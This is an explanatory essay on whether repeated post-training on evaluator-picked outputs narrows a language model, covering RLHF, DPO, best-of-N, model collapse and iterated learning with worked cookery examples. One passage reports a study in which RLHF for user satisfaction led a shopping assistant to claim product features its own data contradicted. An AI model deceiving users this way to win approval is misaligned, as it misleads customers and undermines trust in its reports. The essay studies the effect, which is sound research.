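# Does repeated training on evaluator-approved outputs narrow a model toward the evaluator's beliefs?

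## The training loop and what it would mean for it to narrow a model

A large language model is a program that continues a piece of text, called the prompt. It assigns a probability to every possible continuation and draws one at random according to those probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. Developers first train the model to predict enormous amounts of text, much of it from the internet. The resulting model can reproduce a great deal of information but is a poor assistant. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prompts the raw version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model completes the sentence with George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, gambling law and plant breeders' rights. A later stage, called post-training, turns the model into one that answers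 the question and stops.

Much of post-training is a loop. The model generates outputs, an evaluator selects some of them, and training makes outputs like the selected ones more likely. The changed model then generates again. Each pass through the loop is a round, and the base model is the model before the training under discussion.

Suppose a cookery website uses a model to answer readers' questions. Each week the model drafts ten answers to each of a few hundred questions, an editor keeps the best, and the site's engineers train the model on those. The editor rejects answers that would leave chicken raw in the middle. She prefers butter to oil. She also wrongly believes, as many cooks do, that searing a steak seals in its juices. After some rounds, the model gives safer advice about chicken, recommends butter more often and repeats the mistake about searing. The loop doesn't distinguish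 between these changes, because only the editor's choices reach the model. Here, "the evaluator's beliefs" means the answers and views that an evaluator's choices favour, whether true or false. Does repeating the loop move a model toward those beliefs, and how could anyone tell this from real improvement?

An evaluator can be a person, a model or a program. Paid raters compare answers side by side, and users click a thumbs-up. People are too slow to judge millions of outputs, so developers often train a reward model, a second network that predicts how strongly the raters would favour an output and gives a number called the reward. A judge model is a general language model instructed to grade outputs. A program can compare an answer with a key or run a piece of code. Although a program has no beliefs, its author's decisions affect training as an evaluator's beliefs would. For example, if the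 answer key contains an error, the program rewards the wrong answer.

### How selection changes the model

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example outputs. People may write the examples, or the model may generate candidates and an evaluator may choose among them. Lambert describes a common way of doing the second, called rejection sampling, in which developers draw 10 to 30 or more answers per prompt, score them with a reward model and fine-tune the model on the best ones.

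In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect human comparisons between answers, fit a reward model to them, then have the language model generate answers and train it toward the ones that score well. They usually add a KL penalty, weighted by β, which discourages the model from moving away from the base model. A small β lets it move further to raise its score. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only near the outputs it learned from, and without the penalty the language model may collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), uses no separate reward model. It trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, raising the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. The original version uses one fixed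 set of pairs, so a DPO run is one round unless developers collect new pairs from the updated model.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses a program as the evaluator. In Lambert's example, the model is asked for the sum of all primes below 20, and the program extracts the final number from the answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is 77. For code, the program runs tests. Training may repeat the same problems hundreds or thousands of times.

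Best-of-N selection is simpler. The model drafts N answers and the user sees the one with the highest reward. This doesn't change the model, and it becomes part of the training loop only if someone trains on the selected answers.

### The formula behind several of these methods

Training with a KL penalty seeks as much reward as possible, minus β times the distance from the base model. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence: the average, over the new model's answers, of the logarithm of new probability divided by base probability. This compromise has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues use as the starting point for DPO:

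new probability ∝ base probability × exp(reward / β)

The base probability is how often the base model gives an answer, and the reward is the evaluator's score for that answer. Because of the exponential function, exp, each extra unit of reward multiplies the base probability by the same factor. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the results are then rescaled to add up to 1.

Suppose a model is asked whether searing seals in the juices, and it can answer only "yes" or "no". The base model gives the right answer, "no", 60% of the time and "yes" 40% of the time. The editor's reward is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", and β is 1. "Yes" then has a weight of 0.4 × e ≈ 1.09 and "no" keeps its weight of 0.6, so the new probability of "yes" is 1.09 / (1.09 + 0.6) ≈ 64%. An editor who knew the right answer would reward "no", and the same arithmetic would make "no" more likely instead.

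| β | Share of "yes" if the editor rewards "yes" | Share of "no" if the editor rewards "no" |
|---|---|---|
| before training | 40% | 60% |
| 1 | 64% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 83% | 92% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Small differences in reward can become large differences in answers. Developers usually turn raters' comparisons into rewards with the Bradley–Terry model, which ties the share of raters who prefer one answer to the gap between the two rewards. A 55 to 45 split corresponds to a gap of about 0.2. With β at 0.05, a base model that was evenly divided between the two answers will give the majority's answer 98% of the time after training. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) warn in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* that a slight majority among raters can become a strong preference in the model.

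Answers with equal rewards, however, keep their old proportions, so the formula by itself removes no variety among answers that the evaluator rates equally. A correct method that the base model almost never uses also stays rare relative to a correct method that it uses often. *SAGE* (2026), which states the same formula for RLVR with a KL penalty, treats this as a defect because training then explores little beyond what the base model already tends to produce.

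Over several rounds, the outcome depends on which model the penalty refers to. If it refers to the latest model at the start of each round, the effect of the rewards accumulates, and n rounds at β give the same result as one round at β/n, provided the rewards stay the same. For example, two rounds at β = 1 bring the cookery model to 83% "yes", which is the table's figure for a single round at β = 0.5. If the penalty always refers to the original base model, further rounds change nothing once training has reached the optimum.

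Best-of-N shifts answers in the same direction without any β. The mistaken editor chooses "yes" unless all N drafts are "no", so the share of "yes" is 1 − 0.6ᴺ, or 87% for four drafts and 99% for ten. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves that best-of-N exactly reweights the base model toward high-reward answers, whereas training with a penalty only approximates its own formula. According to *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026), the two methods give similar results when rewards are bounded and some further conditions hold. Ideally, SFT on the selected drafts would reproduce their shares. SFT on one fixed answer per prompt narrows the model more, because its optimum gives that answer all the probability.

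*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) presents the exponential formula as a simplifying assumption, and real training departs from it. The formula treats every prompt separately, but a model uses the same parameters for all of them, so training on questions about steak can change its answers about fish. Lambert reports that many developers of reasoning models have dropped the KL penalty. Without it, nothing in the objective preserves the original proportions among equally rewarded answers, so a run may settle on one of them by chance.

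### Three claims in one word

Saying that the loop narrows a model can mean that the model's typical answer moves toward the evaluator's. It can also mean that its answers to the same prompt become less diverse. In the most serious case, the model loses the ability to give other answers, even on request or over many tries.

A model's typical answer can change without its answers becoming less varied, as it would if the cookery model went from 60% "no" to 60% "yes". Variety can also shrink without an evaluator, as in model collapse, where a model degrades after repeated training on model-generated data. And a model that nearly always gives one answer may still be able to give others. Dierking and colleagues give the example of an assistant that suggests recipes with animal products by default but switches when told the user is vegan. They distinguish a narrow default from a loss of steerability,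 meaning that the model no longer adopts a stated perspective well when told to, and write that "neither implies the other".

Ability is a matter of degree, and a single answer reveals little about it. For questions with a right answer, researchers often use pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each sample has a 1% chance of containing a correct solution, the chance of getting at least one in 100 samples is 63%. If training lowers the chance per sample to one in a million, the chance over 100 samples falls to about one in 10,000. A user who asks once would hardly notice the difference, so each claim needs its own test.

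None of these three changes is bad in itself. Suppose a base model answers 17 × 6 with 102 seven times out of ten and gives various wrong numbers the other three. After RLVR it always answers 102. It has moved toward its evaluator, its answers no longer vary, and it can no longer produce the wrong numbers, but nobody would want those back. Rafailov and colleagues make a similar point about common misconceptions. They argue that a model should know about a mistake that half the population believes, but should not assert it in half its answers on the subject.

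How much variety is desirable depends on the question. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, sort prompts into eight types by which differences between answers a user would care about. Five of their examples show the range:

| Prompt | What should hold steady | What may usefully vary |
|---|---|---|
| What is the largest Spanish-speaking country? | the answer | nothing |
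| Name one Spanish-speaking country. | correctness | the country |
| How many divisors does 196 have? | the answer, 9 | the method |
| Why is Isaac Newton famous? | the facts | the aspect of Newton's work |
| What is a good Mother's Day gift? | very little | the suggestion and the view behind it |

The measure of diversity matters too. In a small study with 22 people, Jain and colleagues found that judge models given a description of the relevant differences agreed closely with people on whether two answers differed in a meaningful way (correlations of 0.90 or higher). The correlation was 0.28 for a measure based on how well the answers compress as computer files. A fall in a diversity score may therefore reflect fewer errors, fewer turns of phrase or fewer ideas. Narrowing is a concern only when the model loses correct answers or reasonable views that it could produce before.

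### Outputs and internal beliefs

All these methods act on outputs. An editor who approves "searing seals in the juices" makes the model more likely to produce that sentence, but the model may or may not come to represent the claim internally as true. Researchers who speak of a model's "belief" usually mean something they can measure. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) treats belief as a combination of how readily the model defends a statement and reasons from it, and how a truth probe scores that statement. A truth probe is a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity and places a statement on a scale where 0 is typical of known falsehoods and 1 of known truths.

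Sturgeon and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 300 in-character answers for each of 15 personas from the past, including Darwin. The models took on the identity in 98% of checks, but false statements that the persona would have believed rose by only 0.05 on the probe's scale, and the models defended them 14% of the time when challenged. A heavier procedure, DPO toward a written description of the character followed by fine-tuning on self-descriptions, raised the probe score by 0.124 and the rate of defence to 62%. So models that play a character similarly can differ in how deeply they adopt its beliefs. The prompt in these tests also told the models whom to play, which makes a shallow performance more likely than it would be for the cookery model. The researchers caution that a probe may track something close to belief, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text, rather than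 belief itself.

RLHF can also make a model's claims diverge from its beliefs. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied a shopping assistant built on Llama-3-8b, a small, older model, before and after RLHF for user satisfaction. When the assistant's own data showed that a product lacked the feature a customer wanted, it claimed the feature anyway in 11.8% of cases before training and 67.9% after. When the data left the matter open, the figure rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. The researchers estimated the model's belief separately, from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers, and concluded that it had become less committed to reporting the truth rather than confused about it. Its claims alone would have suggested that it had come to believe the products were better than they were.

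Training on a set of outputs can also change a model's behaviour on subjects well outside them. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, fine-tuned ten models on short reactions to everyday events such as a late bus, all written from one belief about the self, such as being incapable. On parts of a questionnaire that the training had not covered, such as how the speaker explains events, the models chose replies expressing the trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often, up from about 17%. Models with the "incapable" training also answered "I don't know" to factual questions they had previously got right, three to six times as often as models with the opposite training. The study used texts written in advance, with no evaluator choosing among a model's own outputs and no repeated rounds. Even so, its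 result suggests that an editor who approves only answers about steak may also change the model's answers on other subjects.

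## Retraining on unselected output: model collapse

Suppose the cookery website loses its editor, and each week the engineers train the model on everything it wrote the week before. With nobody selecting among the answers, the mix would stay the same under the exponential formula. In practice it changes, because each new model learns imperfectly from a limited number of outputs. The model can therefore narrow even without an evaluator, which is called model collapse.

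Model collapse became widely known through a *Nature* article, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024), which distinguishes early collapse from late collapse. In early collapse, a model loses information about rare outputs. In late collapse, its outputs bear little resemblance to the original data and often vary much less.

In their language experiment, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a very small model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles cut into blocks of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words). They had the model continue every block, then trained the next model on the continuations. They ran this nine-round process five times. They measured perplexity on real articles, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among at each step, so lower is better. Fine-tuning on real text had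 lowered perplexity from 115 to 34. Training on generated text then raised it by 20 to 28 points. In a second version, they mixed a random 10% of the original text into every round and reported only a minor loss, with perplexity no higher than about 42.

Given a passage about medieval church towers, the model from the ninth round continued with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Overall, the generated text lost variety and became more predictable to the original model, but it also gained errors, including passages that the original model would never have written.

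### How sampling alone removes variety

The simplest example uses a normal distribution, or bell curve, instead of a language model. We draw 100 numbers from it and fit a new bell curve to them by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make those numbers most probable. We then draw 100 numbers from the new curve, fit again, and repeat.

The fitted variance is the average squared distance of the 100 numbers from their own mean. Because that mean is calculated from the same numbers, they are slightly closer to it overall than to the true mean. On average, each round multiplies the variance by 99/100. After 100 rounds, the expected variance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the original. Most chains end up with less than this. The median is only about 13%, lower than the average because a few chains keep a large variance.

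Dividing by 99 instead of 100 corrects the average, but Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance still goes to zero with probability 1. This happens because the random changes multiply, so a rise of 10% followed by a fall of 10% leaves 99% of the original. *Context Collapse* (2026) argues that what happens in almost every run is more informative than an average over runs. Larger samples greatly slow the collapse. With 10,000 numbers per round, the expected variance after 100 rounds is still 99% of the original.

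Rare outputs disappear first. If the variance falls to 37% of its original value and the mean stays the same, numbers more than one original standard deviation from the mean fall from 32% of draws to 10%. Those more than three original standard deviations away fall from one in 370 draws to about one in 1.4 million.

The same happens with separate answers. An answer that a model gives 1% of the time has a 37% chance of not appearing among 100 outputs. For an answer it gives 10% of the time, the chance is about one in 38,000. A learner that only copies the frequencies in its training data can never recover an answer that is missing from that data. A language model gives every text some probability, but it loses an answer in practice once the answer is too rare to appear in the next sample.

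This kind of narrowing doesn't favor any particular answer. The model in the earlier example says "no" 60% of the time when asked whether searing seals in the juices. If each new model matches the frequencies in 100 answers sampled from the previous one, the share of "no" drifts at random, but its expected value stays at 60%. One answer takes over completely after about 135 rounds on average. That answer is "no" in 60% of chains of models and "yes" in the other 40%. An editor who wrongly believes that searing seals in the juices would instead push every chain toward "yes".

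### What changes when the old data stay

In the examples so far, each round's data replace the previous round's. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared this with accumulation, in which the original data stay in the training set and every model's output is added. They trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch in each round on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The "real" data were therefore real only in that they came from outside the loop.

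Prediction error on unseen stories rose from round to round when new stories replaced old ones, but stayed level or fell when the stories accumulated. Accumulation also makes the training set larger, so the researchers tried replacement with equally large sets of purely generated stories. The error still rose, though more slowly.

The paper explains the difference with linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. Under replacement, where each round's data replaces the last, every round adds the same amount of sampling noise, so the nth model has n times the squared error of the first. Under accumulation, where new data is added to the old, round i supplies only 1/i of the training data. Its noise therefore shifts the fit by only 1/i as much and adds 1/i² as much squared error. Because the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, the squared error stays below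 about 1.645 times that of the first model, however many rounds are run.

Dey and Donoho (2024), who also worked on that paper, extend the bound to a large family of standard statistical models in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*. Their proof assumes large datasets and a model whose form fits the data. The table gives the error as a multiple of the first model's.

| Models trained so far | New data replace old | Data accumulate |
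|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.635 |
| no limit | grows without bound | at most 1.645 |

The bound holds even as the original data's share of the total shrinks toward zero, and it requires no new outside data. If the cookery site starts with 100 answers from its original model, adds 100 each week and keeps them all, the share of "no" will typically stay within about six percentage points of 60%, no matter how long the loop runs.

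A model can still narrow somewhat when its error is bounded. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained image generators on photographs of faces. With accumulated data, the later models still produced both men and women but no longer seemed to produce glasses and accessories. The error in this experiment also kept rising, though much more slowly than under replacement. A post-training loop that uses only the latest model's outputs replaces its data, so it lacks the protection that accumulation provides.

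### Conflicting definitions

Researchers disagree about whether collapse is a serious danger partly because they define it differently. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) found eight definitions across 28 papers. Three concern error on real data and require a catastrophic rise, any rise, or a rise without limit. Four others are vanishing variance, the loss of rare data, the loss or blurring of whole clusters of data, and the appearance of outputs unlike anything real. The eighth is a change in how much a model gains from additional data.

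The same result can count as collapse under one definition but not another. In an experiment by Alemohammad and colleagues, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. They called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues took it as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse, because the error had stopped rising. Similarly, Dohmatob and colleagues hold that collapse persists in mixtures of real and generated data unless the generated share shrinks toward zero, but Schaeffer and colleagues list that paper among those that count any increase in error as collapse.

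Model collapse narrows a model only when variance vanishes or when rare data or whole clusters are lost, and rising error is poor evidence of either. Shumailov and colleagues prove that when a bell curve is repeatedly refitted to its own samples, its average distance from the original grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that this happens because the mean drifts, not because the tails disappear.

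Schaeffer, who also worked on the accumulation paper, expects no catastrophe in the first stage of training on web text, because developers keep their old data. He and his colleagues do expect some loss of rare data, though they can't say how much or how fast. They also argue that when each model copies the frequencies in a sample of the previous model's output, the number of rounds before total collapse grows in proportion to the sample size times the entropy of the original data, a measure of its variety. For a dataset the size of the web, total collapse would take trillions of models. A model trained on a few hundred answers per round from a cookery site could collapse much sooner.

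### Drift toward the learner's own biases

Pure copying drifts at random, but most learners find some patterns easier to learn than others. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out the consequences for human languages, which each generation learns from the one before. In their model, a learner hears some sentences, infers which language produced them and then produces sentences for the next learner. Each learner starts with a prior, which gives every possible language a probability before any evidence, and updates it by Bayes' rule:

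posterior probability ∝ prior probability × likelihood

The likelihood of a language is the probability of hearing the sentences the learner heard if that were the language being spoken. Griffiths and Kalish prove that when each learner picks a language at random according to the posterior probabilities, the chance that a learner speaks a given language converges along the chain to that language's prior probability, whatever language the first speaker used.

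Suppose a chain of people learn the past tense of the rare verb "wring", each hearing it once from the person before. Every learner starts with a prior of 80% for the regular form "wringed" and 20% for "wrung". After hearing the verb, they adopt a form at random according to their updated probabilities, then use it 90% of the time and the other form by mistake 10% of the time. A learner who hears "wrung" gives it a probability of 69%. If the first speaker has learned "wrung", the next learner adopts "wringed" with a probability of 37%. That probability rises to 68% by the third learner and 80% by the tenth. It returns to the prior because every learner applies the prior again without any new evidence from the first speaker.

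The proof requires that all learners share the same prior, learn in the same way, know how speakers produce sentences, and sample from the posterior. It also requires that no language, once learned, passes down the chain for ever. Pure copying breaks this last condition, because a chain that has lost an answer can't recover it.

The outcome is less predictable if learners always adopt the most probable language. In the verb example, a prior of 80% would have no effect, because everyone would adopt the form they heard, and slips would lead to an even split. With a prior of 95%, everyone would adopt "wringed" whatever they heard. A leaning can therefore become universal, depending on its strength and on how much evidence each learner gets. Under sampling, convergence to the prior can increase variety, as in a chain that begins with consistent use of "wrung" and ends with a mixture.

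### Language models as learners

Chains of neural networks can behave like chains of Bayesian learners, even though the networks don't apply Bayes' rule explicitly. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) describes an experiment by Carcassi, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik in which 300 generations of small networks learned quantifiers, words like "most" and "some", starting from random meanings. Over the generations, a slight bias in individual networks grew into a consistent pattern in the meanings.

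In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) gave GPT-4 the results of ten coin flips and asked how many of another 100 flips would come up heads. They then simulated ten flips of a coin with that predicted bias and asked again, repeating this for 12 steps in each of 100 chains. The chains began with coins that had a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of heads, and most ended close to 0% or 100%. GPT-4's weights never changed, so the drift came from its existing prior about coins.

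Repeated training can have a similar effect. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, credit Ren and colleagues (2024) with a proof that self-training steadily amplifies a model's prior biases, provided that the model learns from its prompt by approximately Bayesian inference. Guo and colleagues tested the idea on LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, two older open models. In each of ten rounds, a model wrote 50,000 passages, and the researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original base model on them so that every learner started with the same biases, as in the theory.

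By the tenth round, LLaMA-2's rarest quarter of grammatical constructions retained 32% of their original entropy, while the most common quarter retained 88%. Rhetorical questions were among the constructions lost early. Irregular English verb forms declined by 43%. By the third round, regular forms such as "wringed" had replaced rare irregular ones such as "wrung", while "went" lasted until the tenth. Sampling error alone would explain why rare forms disappear but not why regular forms replace them, which suggests a bias in the learner.

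The researchers also tested whether discarding text affects the results by itself. They measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar grammatical structures. Without a filter, the score rose from 0.41 to 0.47 and then fell to 0.31. Keeping a random 70% of the passages gave almost the same final score, 0.33, whereas keeping the 70% that a larger model rated most useful gave 0.48. The improvement therefore came from how the passages were chosen rather than from the smaller amount of text. Guo and colleagues caution that fine-tuning only loosely corresponds to Bayesian learning.

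Common ways of generating text already favour a model's likeliest outputs. Guo and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.8, which raises each token's probability to the power 1.25 before rescaling. For the cookery model's two answers, this would move "no" from 60% to 62% in one round and, with perfect copying, to 98% after ten. Each round has the same effect as training with β = 4 and the logarithm of the model's own probability as the reward. Shumailov and colleagues used beam search, which looks for a highly probable continuation instead of drawing one at random. Both loops therefore involved some selection, although no outside evaluator took part. Such settings can't be the whole explanation, since Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw error rise under replacement even at a temperature of 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, although error rose faster at 0.3.

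A single model can become more uniform by chance, while a shared bias can make many models uniform in the same direction. If the cookery model comes to recommend butter in every answer, that alone doesn't prove the editor's taste was responsible. The engineers would need to train a second copy of the model on the same number of randomly chosen drafts and see whether it ends up recommending butter too.

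## Retraining on the outputs people pick

When people choose which outputs go into the next round of training, a model no longer drifts at random. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) worked out where this kind of retraining leads, with image generators in mind. Midjourney, a commercial image generator, offers four images for a prompt, and the user asks for a larger version of one of them. A public dataset called JourneyDB collects only the enlarged images. Anyone who trains a new generator on JourneyDB is therefore training it on the preferences of Midjourney's users, even if they don't intend to.

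### One round of choosing

In the mathematical version of this loop, a user looks at K outputs from the current model and picks one. Let an output's appeal be exp(reward). The chance that the user picks it is its appeal divided by the total appeal of all K outputs. With two outputs, this is the Bradley–Terry model, so users usually pick what they like better, but not always. The next model trains on the picks alone, by imitation. If it reproduces them perfectly, then

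new probability = old probability × K × average chance of a pick

where the average is over random sets of K − 1 rivals from the current model. An output that wins exactly one time in K keeps its share. When K is very large, the rivals' appeal averages out and the rule becomes

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward)

Suppose the readers of the cookery site now choose between the model's answers. The model is asked when to salt a steak. It recommends salting just before cooking (view A) in 60% of its answers and the night before (view B) in 40%. Both views are reasonable, but readers slightly prefer B, by 0.5 units of reward, so a reader who compares one answer of each kind picks B 62% of the time. The table shows B's share of the model's answers.

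| Rounds | Readers choose between 2 answers | Between 4 | Among very many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 46% | 49% | 52% |
| 5 | 70% | 82% | 89% |
| 10 | 90% | 97% | 99% |

A mild preference becomes near-unanimity within ten rounds. Offering fewer answers slows the change but doesn't alter where it ends.

### Why more rounds act like a smaller β

With very large K, one round of retraining on picked outputs changes the model exactly as RLHF does with a KL penalty of weight β = 1. Each further round multiplies the probabilities by exp(reward) again, so t rounds have the same effect as one ideal RLHF run with β = 1/t (ten rounds correspond to β = 0.1). Ferbach and colleagues call this surprising, because imitating what people picked looks different from maximizing a reward under a penalty.

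Because of this equivalence, findings about a single RLHF run are also evidence about repeated loops. If a run with β at 0.05 makes a model give the same answer to some question almost every time, twenty rounds of retraining on outputs picked by people with the same preferences should too.

The conversion is only approximate when K is small. In the steak example, ten rounds of choosing between two answers have the same effect as about five rounds with very large K, which corresponds to β ≈ 0.2. With four answers, ten rounds have the same effect as nearly eight. The conversion also requires the same rewards in both procedures, but users in the loop judge each new model's outputs directly, so they may notice flaws that a reward model would miss.

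### Where the loop ends

Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average appeal of the model's outputs rises in every round by at least

(K − 1)/K × variance of appeal / highest appeal

If view A has a reward of 0, its appeal is 1 and B's is about 1.65, and average appeal starts at 1.26. With very large K, the formula guarantees a rise of at least 0.06 in the first round, and the actual rise is 0.08. As long as users like some outputs better than others, the next model's outputs will appeal to them more on average. Average appeal can't exceed the highest appeal, so the variance must eventually shrink to zero.

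The variance in how much users like the outputs vanishes, but the outputs themselves can still differ. A second theorem gives the exact limit, which is the base model restricted to its highest-reward outputs, with their probabilities rescaled to add up to 1. Outputs with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities, as they do in an ideal RLHF run, because the update depends on an output only through its reward.

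Suppose the base model, asked how to cook rice, recommends simmering it in a measured amount of water 30% of the time and boiling it like pasta 10% of the time. Readers like these two methods equally and prefer them to all the model's other answers. Each round of retraining on the readers' picks makes both methods more common but keeps their three-to-one ratio, so the model approaches recommending the first 75% of the time and the second 25%.

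However, retraining eventually removes every answer below the top, whether it is wrong or just slightly less popular. The other 60% might include instructions that burn the rice and a good oven method that users like a little less. If the burnt rice trails the favorites by 3 units of reward, one round of choosing among very many answers cuts its share relative to theirs to 5% of what it was. If the oven method trails by 0.1, it still wins 47.5% of direct comparisons, but its relative share falls to 37% of the original after ten rounds and to 0.7% after fifty. So when users dislike errors much more than they dislike their second choices, early rounds mostly improve the model by removing errors, and later rounds mostly narrow it by removing answers that are almost as good as the favorites.

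Exact ties are also fragile. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) proves that if some outputs lie just below the top, a tiny change in rewards can produce a limit that has nothing in common with the old one. In the rice example, adding 0.01 to the reward for simmering would eventually raise its share from 75% to 100%. Ten rounds would only bring it to 77%, so the instability hardly affects a short loop.

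### What the theorem takes for granted

The limit theorem rests on four assumptions, and real training violates each of them to some degree.

- The model has unlimited capacity, so it can change the probability of one answer without disturbing any other, which a real network can't.
- Each new model fits the picks exactly, as if it had unlimited data. With only 100 picks per round, the two rice methods would drift as they do without selection. Once the other answers had gone, one method would take over after about 110 further rounds on average.
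- The base model gives the highest-reward outputs some probability from the start. Picking can make a rare answer common, but under the update rule it can't create a new one. If the base model never suggests the best way to cook rice, the loop converges on the best of what it does suggest.
- The rewards never change. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) drops this assumption and lets users' preferences change along with the model. It lists drifting preferences and a collapse of diversity among the risks.

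### An experiment with images

Ferbach and colleagues illustrated the theory on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, such as planes, cats and ships. They used an image classifier with 92% accuracy in place of human evaluators. In each of ten rounds, the generator produced 50,000 images and then trained on 2,500 of them, selected by simulated choices based on the classifier's scores.

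In the first version, the reward was five times the classifier's probability that an image showed a plane. The generator collapsed to producing planes, as the theorem predicts. In the second version, the reward depended on how confident the classifier was in its prediction, whichever class it predicted. Although this reward did not explicitly favor any class, the classes' shares of the output became more unequal from round to round, with similar results in three separate runs. The classifier's confidence differs between classes, and repeated selection amplified the difference.

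Image quality did not obviously suffer. Precision, which measures how closely generated images resemble real ones, rose in both versions. But a measure that compares the whole collection of generated images with the real collection became much worse, which Ferbach and colleagues attribute mostly to the unequal classes. A developer who checked images one at a time would have seen improvement and missed that the collection was becoming lopsided.

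The second version is more instructive for language models because evaluators rarely set out to favor one view. A rater told to reward clear answers may find familiar opinions clearer. The experiment can't show how strong this effect would be with human raters and text. Class shares also measure only what a generator usually produces, so they don't show whether it could still make a good picture of a neglected class.

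### What fresh data changes

In a third version of the experiment, each round's training data was two thirds real photographs and one third selected images. The classes stayed roughly equal, and the average reward rose for a while, then levelled off.

In the steak example, suppose half of each round's answers come from cookbooks, which recommend salting the night before 40% of the time. Selection pushes B's share up, and the cookbooks pull it back toward 40%. With very large K, the two effects balance when B makes up 52% of the model's answers, and further rounds don't change that share. A single round without the cookbooks would have left B at about the same level. If only 10% of the answers come from cookbooks, B settles at 86%, and at 1% it settles at 98%.

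Fresh data also limits how rare an answer can become. If fresh data makes up half of each round, every answer keeps at least half the share it has in that data, so view A can never fall below 30%, however strongly readers prefer B. If view A were a dangerous mistake about raw chicken that appeared in 60% of the cookbooks, the model would still repeat it at least 30% of the time. Fresh data therefore prevents the loss of good answers only if it contains them, and it also makes its mistakes harder to remove.

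Keeping old data is a weaker safeguard here than it is without selection. Suppose the site keeps its original answers and adds an equally large batch of readers' picks each round. After ten rounds, B's share is 64% instead of 99%. But it keeps rising toward 100% as the original answers become a smaller part of the total.

Ferbach and colleagues prove two general results about loops with fresh data. Average appeal stays above its level in the fresh data, so some of the improvement is permanent. And if selected outputs make up less than 1/K of the training data, the model can move only a limited distance from the fresh data. For example, if users choose among four outputs and the picks are 20% of the data, no output can become more than four times as common as it is in the fresh data. Both results also hold if saved outputs from the base model replace the fresh data, so developers with no outside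 source can use those instead.

Zhao and colleagues add that below the same threshold of 1/K, the loop converges to a single mix of outputs wherever it starts. Small errors in the rewards then have small effects. For example, if users choose between two outputs and their picks make up a quarter of the data, changing every reward by up to 0.1 can shift at most 2.5 percentage points of probability. When K is very large, convergence requires only some fresh data, provided the base model already produces the top outputs with some probability. It is not yet known whether loops with a moderate K and less fresh data always converge.

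### When evaluators disagree

The discussion so far has assumed that all users have the same preferences. Real raters differ, and those who take part may not be typical of users. Ferbach and colleagues point to a set of image ratings whose documentation includes a warning that the raters were mostly Western, educated and from rich countries. A reward model trained on those ratings helped to select images for another large dataset, LAION-Aesthetics.

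Zhao and colleagues treat disagreement as random variation around a common reward, drawn separately for each output. The loop then ends much as before, with the outputs that have the highest average appeal. Because appeal grows exponentially with the score, strong approval from some raters can outweigh mild approval from all of them. With very large K, a dish that half the raters score at +2 and half at −2 has an average appeal of 3.8, so it replaces a dish that everyone scores at +1, which has an appeal of 2.7.

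This treatment leaves out people who consistently want something different. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (Wei and Zhang, 2025) gives a formula in which each group of users compares outputs by its own standard. Wei and Zhang wrote it for malicious users, but it applies equally to sincere ones. Suppose 60% of readers prefer to salt just before cooking and 40% prefer the night before, each by 2 units of reward. With very large K, the minority's view settles at 37% of the model's answers, whatever its share at the start. When that view becomes rare, its supporters can still find it among the many answers, and their picks bring it back. If both preferences are only 0.5 units strong, the minority's view settles at 9%.

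If readers see only two answers at a time, the minority's view disappears. Many of its supporters see two majority answers and can't pick one they agree with, and when the pair is mixed, the majority's answer usually wins. Whether a minority view survives can therefore depend on how many answers people see, as well as on how many people hold it. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026), a theoretical study of retraining with several sets of preferences, also argues that collapse isn't inevitable.

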